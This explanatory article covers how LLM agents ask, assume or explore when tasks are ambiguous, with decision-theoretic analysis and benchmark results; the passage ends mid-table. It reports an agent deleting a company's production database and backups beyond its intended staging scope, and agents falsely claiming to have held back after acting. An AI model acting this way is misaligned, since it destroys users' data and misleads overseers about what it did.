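# How LLM agents handle ambiguous tasks: asking, assuming and exploring, and how these tendencies are measured

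## What makes an agent's task ambiguous?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database. People ask agents to write software, book trips and maintain servers, but they seldom spell out everything the work requires. The agent then has to settle what its instructions leave open, such as which file the user means, what the finished report should contain, or whether a live system is off limits. It can ask the user, assume an answer, or look for evidence in the files and records it can access. Much research from 2025 and 2026 tries to measure which of these an agent tends to do and how well the choice serves the user.

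Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old backups" on a company's server. "Old" may mean past a certain age, say ninety days, or replaced by a newer copy, and the two readings pick out different files. If a database's only backup is seven months old, the agent would delete it under the first reading but keep it under the second, because nothing newer exists. Under the second reading, the agent would delete a copy made yesterday morning if another was made that evening, even though the morning copy is well under ninety days old.

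### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, supplies its context, runs its tool calls and determines how it can reach the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* by Bolin (2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools, and notes on the working directory and the agent's permissions. The model returns either a message or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. For a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of calls. It stops when the model returns a message for the user, which may be a report of finished work or a question. Some harnesses also give the model a tool for asking questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*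 by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one.

A test of an agent is therefore always a test of a model and a harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. In the backups case, a harness might load a file containing the company's retention policy into the prompt, and the model would then never face two readings. If the harness left the file out, the same model would have to deal with both.

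Misreading a request does more harm when an agent does it than when a chatbot does. A chatbot's user can read the answer and object before anything happens, but an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "handle" a request. The word could mean paying it, rejecting it or notifying the user, and the agent in the example pays overdue tickets based on an assumption. Mistakes also compound, since each step builds on the results of earlier ones.

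*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The user meant the work to stay there, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. A harness can require a human to approve each action, but this check is weaker than it looks. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure cited in the paper. Most of those prompts may concern harmless actions, so the figure does not prove carelessness, though Anthropic itself treats approval fatigue as a problem.

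### What counts as underspecified

A task is underspecified when its wording and the available context do not determine which course of action the user wants. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this ambiguity and defines it formally. A query q is ambiguous if A(q), the set of valid solutions consistent with it, contains more than one solution (|A(q)| > 1). The paper's example is a query that depends on the meaning of "seniority", which could be age, rank in the organisation or date of joining.

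Taken literally, this condition covers almost every task. An agent can delete a hundred files in any order, and each order is a different solution. Dutta and colleagues therefore add a set of user preferences, P, which contains only the specifications needed to get from the query to the solution the user has in mind. P leaves out details the user does not care about, and the agent can make any reasonable assumption about those. In the backups example, P would contain the meaning of "old" and perhaps the choice of server, but not the order of deletion. The gap therefore depends on the user as well as the wording. Two users can type the same sentence when one has a firm view of what "old" means and the other would accept either reading, and the agent cannot tell which user it is working for.

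In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) test which gaps matter by removing a piece of information from a complete task, running agents on the incomplete version several times and comparing the end states. A gap is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed and the results vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably infer what is missing. From 13 tasks in a simulated software company, they produced 233 incomplete versions, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. We can infer little about everyday requests from these proportions, because the method tends to remove information that looks important and hard to guess. The labels also depend on the agents tested, since some divergent gaps would be benign for agents that guess better.

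The remaining 18 versions were no longer underspecified. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. This is a different task, and an agent given it has no sign that anything is missing.

### Ambiguous sentences and ambiguous tasks

Linguists call a sentence ambiguous when its words or grammar allow several meanings. An agent can run into trouble without this kind of ambiguity, and the ambiguity doesn't always cause trouble. For example, in "delete the old backups and logs", "old" may apply to the backups alone or to the logs as well. If every log on the server is old, both readings lead to the same deletions, so the agent doesn't need to choose between them.

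The more dangerous case is a clearly worded request that the agent's environment makes ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The request presupposes that exactly one reservation fits, so it becomes a problem only if the airline's records hold two under that name. The paper treats the agent's evidence as the set of all situations that could have produced what the agent has observed so far. The claim that exactly one reservation fits is settled if it holds in every one of those situations, refuted if it holds in none, and open if it holds in only some. A search tool that returns only the first match leaves the claim open, however carefully the agent reads the request.

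A task is ambiguous if the readings consistent with the evidence call for actions that differ in a way the user cares about. An agent can therefore sometimes resolve the ambiguity by checking the records, without anyone explaining the request. For example, "old backups" could mean backups more than ninety days old or backups with newer replacements. If a directory listing shows that these are the same files, the agent doesn't need to know which meaning the user intended.

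Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with ambiguous instructions. Zhao and colleagues quote a 1958 American Law Institute text, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. An LLM agent is not a legal agent in this sense, and the rule doesn't specify how much a careful reader should realise, which is most of the difficulty.

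Decision theorists use the word "ambiguity" differently, for choices in which the probabilities are unknown. The usual example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn from 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning, but the odds of a bet on black are unknown. A task can be ambiguous in one sense and not the other. If past requests showed that 70% of users who write "old backups" mean age, the agent would know its odds and a decision theorist would speak of risk. The task would still be ambiguous, because the two readings would lead to different deletions. Conversely, an order to restart a particular server can be clear even if no one knows how likely the restart is to succeed.

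### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

Information can fall short in several ways. Trinh and colleagues had annotators plant gaps in 300 programming and database tasks, and their examples show the differences well:

- **Missing information** is a requirement stated nowhere the agent has been given. A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, and no source gives a time limit.
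- **Ambiguous information** is present but allows several reasonable readings. A request covers "countries in the Middle East", and people draw up that list differently.
- **Contradictory information** consists of statements that cannot all hold. A question asks about schools in northern California and then names schools in the south.

Trinh and colleagues' tests contained 1,131 gaps. Information was missing in 42% of them, ambiguous in 36% and contradictory in 22%. They controlled this mix, so it is not an estimate of how often real users leave each kind of gap.

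The distinction between missing and ambiguous information is not sharp. "Quick", for example, could equally be called ambiguous. "Old backups" could mean backups past a certain age or backups that have been replaced, and once the user has chosen age, the number of days is still missing. Writers also use the terms differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user means, and underspecified if the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are absent. Pu and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Most tests of agents need a wider usage, in which underspecification covers both.

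Studies differ on whether agents notice vague wording or missing information more easily. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that ambiguity tends to be easier to notice, because the competing readings are present in the request, while missing facts leave no trace. Pu and colleagues found roughly the reverse when they compared ways of degrading a task with one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the information entirely sometimes made its absence easier to recognise. The likely explanation is that some deletions are easier to notice than others. An agent can notice that a file name is missing because its next tool call needs one, but it can carry on working without a prohibition that has been removed.

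Many gaps also become apparent only after the agent starts working. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, their database tasks with and without access to the databases. Its questions resolved 61% of the gaps with access, but only 11% when it had just the written task and a way to ask. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because both halves of a conflict often appear in the task text.

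### Goals, context and constraints

The role of the missing or unclear information also matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests models and harnesses on incomplete tasks, distinguishes three roles. The goal is the final state or product that the user wants. Context is the entities, inputs and operating details needed to produce it. Constraints are limits on how the agent may produce it, such as access rules, required approvals and things it must preserve. Each can be ambiguous or missing, which gives six combinations. The table illustrates each combination with a variation on the backups task.

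| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | "Sort out the old backups": deleting them, compressing them and moving them to cheaper storage all fit | The user names the backup folder and does not mention what should happen to it |
| **Context** | "Clear out the old backups": old by age, or old because a newer copy exists | "Delete the backups past the retention period", when no available file or message gives the period |
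| **Constraint** | "Be careful with the finance backups": ask first, or leave them alone | The company must keep finance backups for seven years, and nobody has told the agent |

Some cases could fit in more than one cell. For example, the meaning of "old" is context because it identifies the files to act on, but it is also part of the goal because it determines what the server should look like afterwards. Contradictions have no column, though they can affect any of the three rows. Other researchers classify ambiguity differently. Pu and colleagues treat inputs as a fourth category, while Ji and colleagues vary how clear the action is, how certain its target is and how far the damage from a mistake would spread.

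The bottom right cell differs from the others because the failure can be hard to notice. An agent without a goal or the right file will usually get stuck or produce something visibly wrong. An agent with no information about the seven-year rule can delete the finance backups and correctly report that the work is finished. Completion (whether the agent did the work) and compliance (whether it respected the user's limits) are therefore separate things to measure.

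### Three ways to respond

An agent can handle the backups request with one of three broad strategies. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) is the source of the names for the first two, conservative and aggressive. A conservative agent relies only on what the user has stated or what it has observed, so it asks which backups count as old, or stops. An aggressive agent assumes a cutoff, such as ninety days, and starts deleting. An exploratory agent reads the backup scripts, the file dates and any retention policy it can find, or works out what each interpretation of the request would remove, before it chooses an interpretation.

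## What are the conservative, aggressive and exploratory strategies?

When a task leaves something unclear, a conservative agent asks the user, an aggressive agent makes its own assumption, and an exploratory agent looks for evidence in its environment or compares several interpretations of the task.

These definitions apply to each gap separately. While clearing out old backups, an agent might ask what "old" means, look up which server holds the files, and assume that nobody needs a record of the deletions. An agent can also make an assumption without noticing the gap, for example by taking "old" to mean ninety days without considering other meanings. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), which extracts such assumptions from code written by language models, defines them as things that the prompt does not state but the code treats as true, where an alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the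 code behave differently. If a prompt asks for password storage without naming a method of scrambling the passwords, the choice of method is an implicit assumption, because different methods turn the same password into different outputs.

### The backups task under each strategy

Suppose the server holds these three files, among others:

- a seven-month-old backup of the orders database, which is the only one
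- a backup of the customer database from yesterday morning, with a newer copy from the evening
- a year-old payroll backup, with several newer copies

If "old" means more than ninety days old, the orders and payroll files should be removed. If it means replaced by a newer copy, the customer and payroll files should be removed.

A conservative agent first checks whether its instructions, or anything it has already read, define "old". If neither does, it asks the user whether "old" means past a certain age or replaced by a newer copy, and what the cutoff is if it means age. It deletes nothing while it waits. If the user replies "anything we have a newer copy of", the agent deletes the customer and payroll files and keeps the orders file. If no reply comes, it leaves all three files in place and tells the user what it needs to know.

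An aggressive agent assumes "old" means more than ninety days, lists the files past that age, deletes the orders and payroll backups, and reports that it has finished. It uses tools and looks at dates only to apply its assumption. Every command succeeds, so nothing in the run shows that the company has lost its only copy of the orders database.

An exploratory agent lists all the files with their dates, reads the script that makes the backups and searches for a retention policy. If the script removes each copy once a newer one has passed its checks, that supports the second reading, and the agent deletes the customer and payroll files. If the agent finds nothing useful, it still has to ask, assume or stop. Even the script only shows how the company has treated backups before, and the user may want something different today. Few retention scripts would settle the question under the test of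 Zhao and colleagues, which allows no exceptions. In practice, the difference between acting on evidence and guessing is one of degree.

Exploration can change the agent's environment. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) limits it to read-only calls. Whenever the main agent proposes an action that would change the environment, a second agent pauses it, looks up missing facts and approves or rejects the action. In the paper's example, a user asks for the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items. Viewing the cart before ordering reveals them. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) allows broader exploration, prompting the agent to try different actions, observe their effects and note which ones are reversible. This is reasonable on a test copy of a server, but trying out a deletion on the live server could cause the damage that exploration is meant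 to prevent.

### Mixed forms

Many agents state an assumption and proceed. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, makes this a formal step. Before deriving anything, its main solver records in a ledger how it interprets the problem and which definitions and conventions it will use. Later steps cite the entries they depend on, so a researcher can trace the consequences of each choice. On the backups task, an agent doing this would write that it is treating anything over ninety days as old, then start deleting. This is still the aggressive strategy, because the assumption determines which files it deletes. The note is most useful if the user reads it before the deletion or can undo the deletion afterwards.

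An assumption can be wrong even when the agent states it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. With all the targeted details removed, 48% to 93% of responses showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap, depending on the agent and question set. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and answered anyway. In three of the four conditions, these answers lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing. This is probably because agents notice large gaps more readily, and large gaps do more harm whatever the agent writes about them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse.

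An agent can also do the undisputed part first. The year-old payroll backup is old on either reading, so the agent could delete it while asking about the other two files. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this option in a mathematical model of several agents that share one human. In each period, an agent can search for the missing information or do work that does not depend on it. It can also submit a question and carry on while it waits, withdrawing the question if a search finds the answer first.

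This only works if the agent correctly judges which parts are independent. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested two models on software projects with incomplete requirements, and compared asking all questions before coding with asking throughout. For one model, 30 tasks passed only when the questions came first, and seven passed only when the agent could keep asking. For the other, the figures were 29 and three. Agents that could alternate between asking and coding may have written some code before the requirements it depended on were settled, and then had to change it when later answers overturned their decisions.

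A third combination is to explore and then offer the user options. On the backups task, the agent would work out which files each reading would delete and show the user both lists. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) treats a request as a set of candidate readings and a clarifying question as a way to remove, refine or add candidates. One example is a request to make a program "asynchronous without breaking existing assistants", where a useful question is whether a call should return a result or an identifier for a job that will finish later. The user may not be able to choose well if the list omits the right reading. If the agent never considers replacement by a newer copy as a criterion, it may offer cutoffs of thirty, sixty and ninety days, all of which would delete the orders backup.

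Finally, an agent can be conservative without asking a question, by declining to act. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an agent that pauses should block its next tool call, state what is missing, and then ask a question, run one limited check or hand over to a person. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both refusals and questions as abstention, but excludes silent halts because they give the user nothing to act on. It tested 17 models on tasks where the agent should have held back, and in 17.8% of runs the agent avoided the critical action but neither refused nor asked. Outright refusal may be rare when the request is harmless but vague. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness on server and software maintenance, and none refused in more than 2.5% of runs.

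### The planning commitment study

The October 2026 study *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* compares conservative and aggressive agents under controlled conditions. It defines them by which facts their plans may use. A conservative agent uses only facts it has observed or been given in the task description. These are seldom enough to plan all the way to the goal, so the agent plans as far as an intermediate step, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan once that step succeeds. An aggressive agent fills in every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

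In the paper's notation, I is the task and h_k is the record of actions and observations before planning round k. I may include K, a set of statistics about the hidden facts. A conservative plan depends on h_k and on I without K, while an aggressive plan also depends on K.

The researchers built two text-based environments with 100 problems each. In Coin Collector, the agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows where it starts and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. Some aggressive agents received ten statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. The second environment is a simplified version of ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with five rooms, fifteen containers or pieces of furniture, and fifteen objects. The agent has to move an object to another room, such as slippers to the hall cabinet,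 without knowing where anything is. It gets no statistics, so it can base its assumptions only on common sense.

The language model worked in one of two roles. As a planner, it wrote the actions itself. As a formalizer, it described the problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional program computed the actions. The prompts determined the strategy. Conservative agents received the instruction "Do NOT assume any information", while aggressive agents had to infer whatever was missing. The main results therefore measure the consequences of each strategy, not which one a model would choose by itself.

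The table gives averages over three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) on Coin Collector with all connections hidden.

| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative planner | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive planner | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive planner with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conservative formalizer | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
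| Aggressive formalizer | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Aggressive formalizer with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Success rates were similar within each role, but conservative agents had far fewer failed attempts. Aggressive agents with statistics needed about 40% fewer model calls than conservative ones, while aggressive planners without statistics needed only 13% fewer. Aggressive planners without statistics failed more often when the coin was farther away, averaging 1.9 failures at two moves and 4.2 at five or six. Conservative planners almost never failed at any distance, but their calls rose from 3.1 to 6.6 as the distance grew.

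The 40% figure reflects better information as well as a different strategy. The study did not give conservative agents the statistics, because it treats even choosing the next room based on them as commitment. The statistics were also exactly right, because the researchers calculated them from the test problems themselves. An agent that used them only to decide where to look first might have saved many of the same calls with fewer failures, but the study did not test one.

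On the household tasks, conservative planners again failed less often and made more calls than aggressive ones. With DeepSeek-Flash, they averaged 1.3 failed attempts and 5.7 calls, compared with 2.8 and 3.8 for aggressive planners. But conservative formalizers failed more often than aggressive ones with both models that ran the full set, and made two to three times as many calls. They solved only 63% of the problems with DeepSeek-Flash and 30% with Qwen3.8-27B. The models probably struggled to describe this environment in PDDL at all, in which case we can learn little about commitment from these failures.

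The environment in this study also rejects impossible actions without changing anything, so an agent that makes a wrong assumption only has to try again. Errors did not always surface immediately, however. In 20% of the aggressive agents' planning rounds in Coin Collector, a move led to a different room from the one in the plan, and the environment nearly always rejected a later action in the same round. An agent that deletes the wrong backup would get no such rejection to reveal its mistake.

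The researchers conclude that models treated the statistics almost as facts. Aggressive formalizers drew many of their unobserved connections from the statistics, and relied on high-probability connections much more than less likely ones. This could be sensible, since an agent that must commit to a single map should choose the most likely one, and PDDL makes it hard to express that a connection exists with 86% probability. More worryingly, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes added back a likely connection after observing that it did not exist. Its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem when it had the statistics. The other two models did not show this rise. The researchers did not test what happens when the statistics are wrong.

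The study also tried two hybrid strategies on Coin Collector. In the "fixed" version, the agent began aggressively and became conservative after a certain number of failures. With statistics, fixed planners averaged 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 for purely aggressive planners. In the "free" version, the model could choose between setting an intermediate goal and inferring what was missing. With statistics, free planners performed almost exactly like aggressive ones. Without statistics, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 1.1 and 1.2 failed attempts as free planners, compared with 3.1 and 2.6 as aggressive planners, which suggests they made fewer assumptions when they had less to base them on. However, as a fixed formalizer with statistics, DeepSeek-Flash failed more often than under either pure strategy, mainly because it lost track of which room it was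 in.

### Different labels for the same behaviour

The study's "conservative" agent has no user to ask. When it runs out of known facts, it walks into an unexplored room and looks around, so it is exploratory under the definitions at the start of this section. Every problem had a clear goal, and the agent could discover all the missing facts by itself, so the experiment is best read as comparing exploring with assuming. The study also defines aggression differently, since it counts choosing a room on a hunch about where it leads as commitment. An exploratory agent often needs such hunches to decide where to look first.

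Other researchers use different labels. Wen and colleagues label responses "Ask", "Assume" or "Unaware". "Assume" and "Unaware" are both aggressive by our definition, and there is no label for exploring, although their agents search constantly. Ji and colleagues sort the runs in which an agent took no action into "Ask", "Refuse" and "Defer". "Defer" includes runs that end with an analysis or a rehearsal of the commands, so some of those agents may have explored thoroughly. Rates from different studies can be compared only after checking what each label includes.

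### How to tell which strategy a run followed

To classify a run, an observer finds the earliest action that depends on the gap and identifies the strategy from what happened before it. On the backups task, that action is the first deletion of a file that the two readings treat differently. The tool categories in *AgentAbstain* help find such actions, since they separate tools that look up or verify information from tools that change something.

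| Strategy | What the record has to contain | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | A question about the gap, or an explanation for stopping, before any action that depends on it. Later actions follow the user's answer. | The agent deletes a disputed file and asks afterwards. |
| Aggressive | An action that depends on a detail which neither the user nor any observation supplied. | An earlier message or tool result supplies the detail. |
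| Exploratory | Tool results that bear on the gap, or a comparison of several readings, followed by an action that fits the findings. | The agent ignores the findings, or looks only after acting. |

Ji and colleagues score completed actions by comparing the environment before and after the run. This reliably shows whether the agent changed the right object, but not which strategy it used. An agent that guessed correctly would get the same score as one that had read the retention policy. The agent's own report can also be false. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint in *AgentAbstain*, the agent took the critical action or delivered the requested answer but claimed to have held back.

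An agent that looks something up is exploratory only if it uses the result. For example, an agent that reads the retention policy and then applies its own ninety-day cutoff is aggressive. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs in each of two environments. In 20 of the household runs and 10 of the runs with everyday apps, the agent had already seen the information it needed.

Agents also routinely list files and read scripts. A full-information run, which gives the agent the same task with nothing withheld, provides a baseline for this behavior. Searches beyond that baseline in the incomplete version are evidence of exploration. A more direct test would be to change the policy in the file and see whether the agent deletes different backups.

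It is harder to tell whether an aggressive agent noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues used a language model to judge this from the agents' reasoning records and final answers. On 192 responses, its labels closely matched human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Both the model and the human labellers relied on what the agent wrote, so they would count an agent as unaware if it recognised the ambiguity without mentioning it.

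## When does it pay to ask, to guess or to look?

An agent should ask when the answer would prevent, on average, more loss than asking would cause. Decision theorists call this preventable loss the value of information, and have used it since the 1960s to decide when a test or survey is worth its price. The same calculation covers guessing and looking, so it can identify the best strategy for a task if someone can supply the probabilities and losses.

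### The value of an answer

Let θ be the reading the user has in mind, and L(a, θ) the loss from taking action a when θ is correct. An agent that acts now has to choose one action without knowing θ. Its best choice is the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average over all readings weighted by their probabilities. An agent that knew θ could choose the best action for that reading. The value of information (VoI) is the difference between the two:

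VoI = min_a E[L(a, θ)] − E[min_a L(a, θ)]

The value of an answer is never negative, because an agent can ignore one that doesn't help. It is zero if the same action is best under every reading of the task, however unsure the agent is about which reading is right.

In the backups task, suppose there is a 70% chance that "old" refers to age and a 30% chance that it refers to replaced copies. Deleting files under the wrong reading gives a loss of 10, deleting them under the right one gives no loss, and asking a question gives a loss of 1. If the agent guesses, it should choose age, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Knowing the right reading would reduce this to zero, so the answer is worth 3. The agent should ask, because this is more than the loss of 1 from asking.

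The agent can also search the server for a script or policy that explains what "old" means. Suppose searching adds 0.5 to the loss and has a 60% chance of finding the answer, but otherwise tells the agent nothing. If the agent guesses whenever the search fails, its expected loss is 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7. If it asks instead, its expected loss is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9, the lowest of the four options. The table shows how the best option, in bold, changes with the losses.

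| Situation | Guess | Ask | Look, then guess | Look, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 3 | 1 | 1.7 | **0.9** |
| A wrong deletion costs only 2 | **0.6** | 1 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| The user is away, and a question costs 8 | 3 | 8 | **1.7** | 3.7 |
| Looking costs 0.8 | 3 | **1** | 2 | 1.2 |

If deleted files go to a folder from which the user can restore them, the penalty for a wrong deletion might be only 2. Guessing is then best, even though the agent is as unsure as before.

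All four results follow from one rule. Searching first is worthwhile only if the loss from searching is less than the expected loss from guessing or asking, whichever is lower, multiplied by the chance that the search will settle the matter. With the original values, asking has the lower expected loss, at 1, and the threshold for searching is 0.6. A search is therefore worthwhile if its loss is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8.

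The example assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, which is unlikely for backups. If the user meant replaced copies, deleting by age destroys the only backup of the orders database, while the opposite mistake does less harm. Suppose the losses from these mistakes are 10 and 2. Deleting by age still has an expected loss of 3, but deleting replaced copies has an expected loss of only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The best guess is now the less likely reading, and the value of an answer falls from 3 to 1.4.

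The calculation also assumes that the user's answer is always right. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, perhaps after misreading the question, following the answers adds an expected loss of 1 to the loss from asking. With the original figures, asking at once would then have a total expected loss of 2, more than looking and then guessing.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor guide

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty. Some training methods, including the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, also use it as a reward. In the backups example, the initial uncertainty is 0.88 bits, and a reliable answer removes all of it. The information gain is the same whether the penalty for a wrong deletion is 10 or 2, but asking is better than guessing only when the penalty is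 10.

An agent that chooses questions by information gain can also end up asking ones whose answers don't affect the task. If it has no idea which of eight colleagues made the backups, learning the name would provide 3 bits of information. Learning what "old" means would provide less than one bit, but only that answer determines which files to delete.

### Early uses in software

Software assistants faced this choice well before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

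Horvitz assigned a utility to each action, both for a user who wanted the service and for one who did not. With p as the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Asking and doing nothing have similar formulas. Each formula gives a straight line when plotted against p, and the best choice changes where two of the lines cross. For example, suppose the loss is 10 for an unwanted appointment, 4 for a missed one and 1 for a question. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, because its expected loss, 4p, is then less than 1. Acting is best when p is above 0.9, because its expected loss, 10(1 − p), is then less than 1. Asking is best in between.

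These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should then need a higher probability before acting. LookOut could also do only part of the job when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify a specific day and time, it displayed the most relevant week or month and left the user to finish the appointment.

LookOut only had to decide whether to offer one service, but an agent with an incomplete request may have many questions to choose from. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked such questions by their expected value. They collected 77,097 posts from three technical help forums, each with a clarifying question from a reader and the author's answer. For a new post, their system found the ten most similar posts in the collection and used the questions and answers attached to them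 as candidates. It scored each question q on a post p as follows:

EVPI(q | p) = Σ_a P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. P is the probability of receiving answer a, and U is the usefulness of the post with that answer added. Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate both. Their example is a user who needs help configuring Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because any likely answer helps. Asking whether the user runs one exact version on one type of processor is worse, because "no" leaves most possibilities open.

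Ten experts judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, two experts to each post. In 27.7% of cases, the expected-value system's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a neural network of similar size that didn't calculate expected value, and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers excluded the question originally asked on the forum, the neural models showed no statistically significant differences.

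Rao and Daumé's formula, unlike the value of information, does not subtract the value of acting without an answer. Subtracting it would lower every question's score by the same amount, so the ranking would not change. But without the subtraction, the score cannot be used to tell whether even the best question is worth asking.

### Estimating the numbers with a language model

An LLM agent rarely has a table of probabilities and costs, so recent methods get the model to estimate some of them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, start with a list of things the user might want and proceed as follows:

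1. The model assigns a probability to each possibility on the list.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how a user with each goal would answer. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, which keeps the number of possible answers small.
3. It adds each possible answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
4. The method calculates how much the answer would improve the best available action on average, then subtracts a fixed cost per question.
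5. The agent asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Two were guessing games in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or diagnose one of 15 medical conditions, for 10 points. In the other two, the agent predicted which of three flights a user would choose, based on five earlier choices, and shopped online from requests with details removed. They compared the method with alternatives that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

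They also varied the penalty for each question in the guessing games with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The table compares total reward after subtracting these penalties.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method had a clear advantage when the penalty for asking was moderate but lost at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20, the best alternative was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities should do at least that well on average, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The method's negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

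Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of each outcome. For example, the researchers chose to value a medical diagnosis ten times as much as an animal.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, derive the probabilities from the agent's tools instead. Each tool has parameters, such as a contact's name or phone number, which often have a limited set of valid values. Their agent, SAGE-Agent, assigns a probability of 1 to a parameter the user has specified. If the user hasn't specified it and n values remain possible, each value gets a probability of 1/n. If the possible values are unlimited, the parameter gets a very small fixed probability. The agent treats the parameters as independent and multiplies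 these probabilities to estimate how likely a complete tool call is to be right.

For example, a user might ask the agent to call "Alex from work" when the address book contains two people named Alex. If only one has a work number, one possibility remains and the agent doesn't need to ask. If the agent does ask, it uses the answer to rule out values and recalculates.

In the backups task, a deletion tool might have a parameter that can be either "age" or "replaced". SAGE-Agent would give each a probability of 0.5, even if 70% of past users had meant age. An answer would raise the chance of a correct call from 0.5 to 1, so the question has a value of 0.5. The method treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so this value is the same whether a mistake deletes a database or opens the wrong calendar.

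SAGE-Agent's cost formula also doesn't match the actual burden on a user. It adds λ, which the researchers fixed at 0.5, for each previous question about the same parameter, so the first question about any parameter has zero cost. This discourages repetition but doesn't account for whether the user is busy or away. The agent stops asking when the best question's value minus its cost falls below 10% of the best tool call's probability, when it is confident enough to act, or when it reaches a limit on questions.

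Suri and colleagues tested the agent on requests involving documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. A simulated user answered the agent's questions. The table gives results for ambiguous requests with GPT-4o. Coverage is the share of tool calls with the correct parameters.

| Method | Coverage | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 |
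| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| ProCOT | 54.3% | 2.07 |
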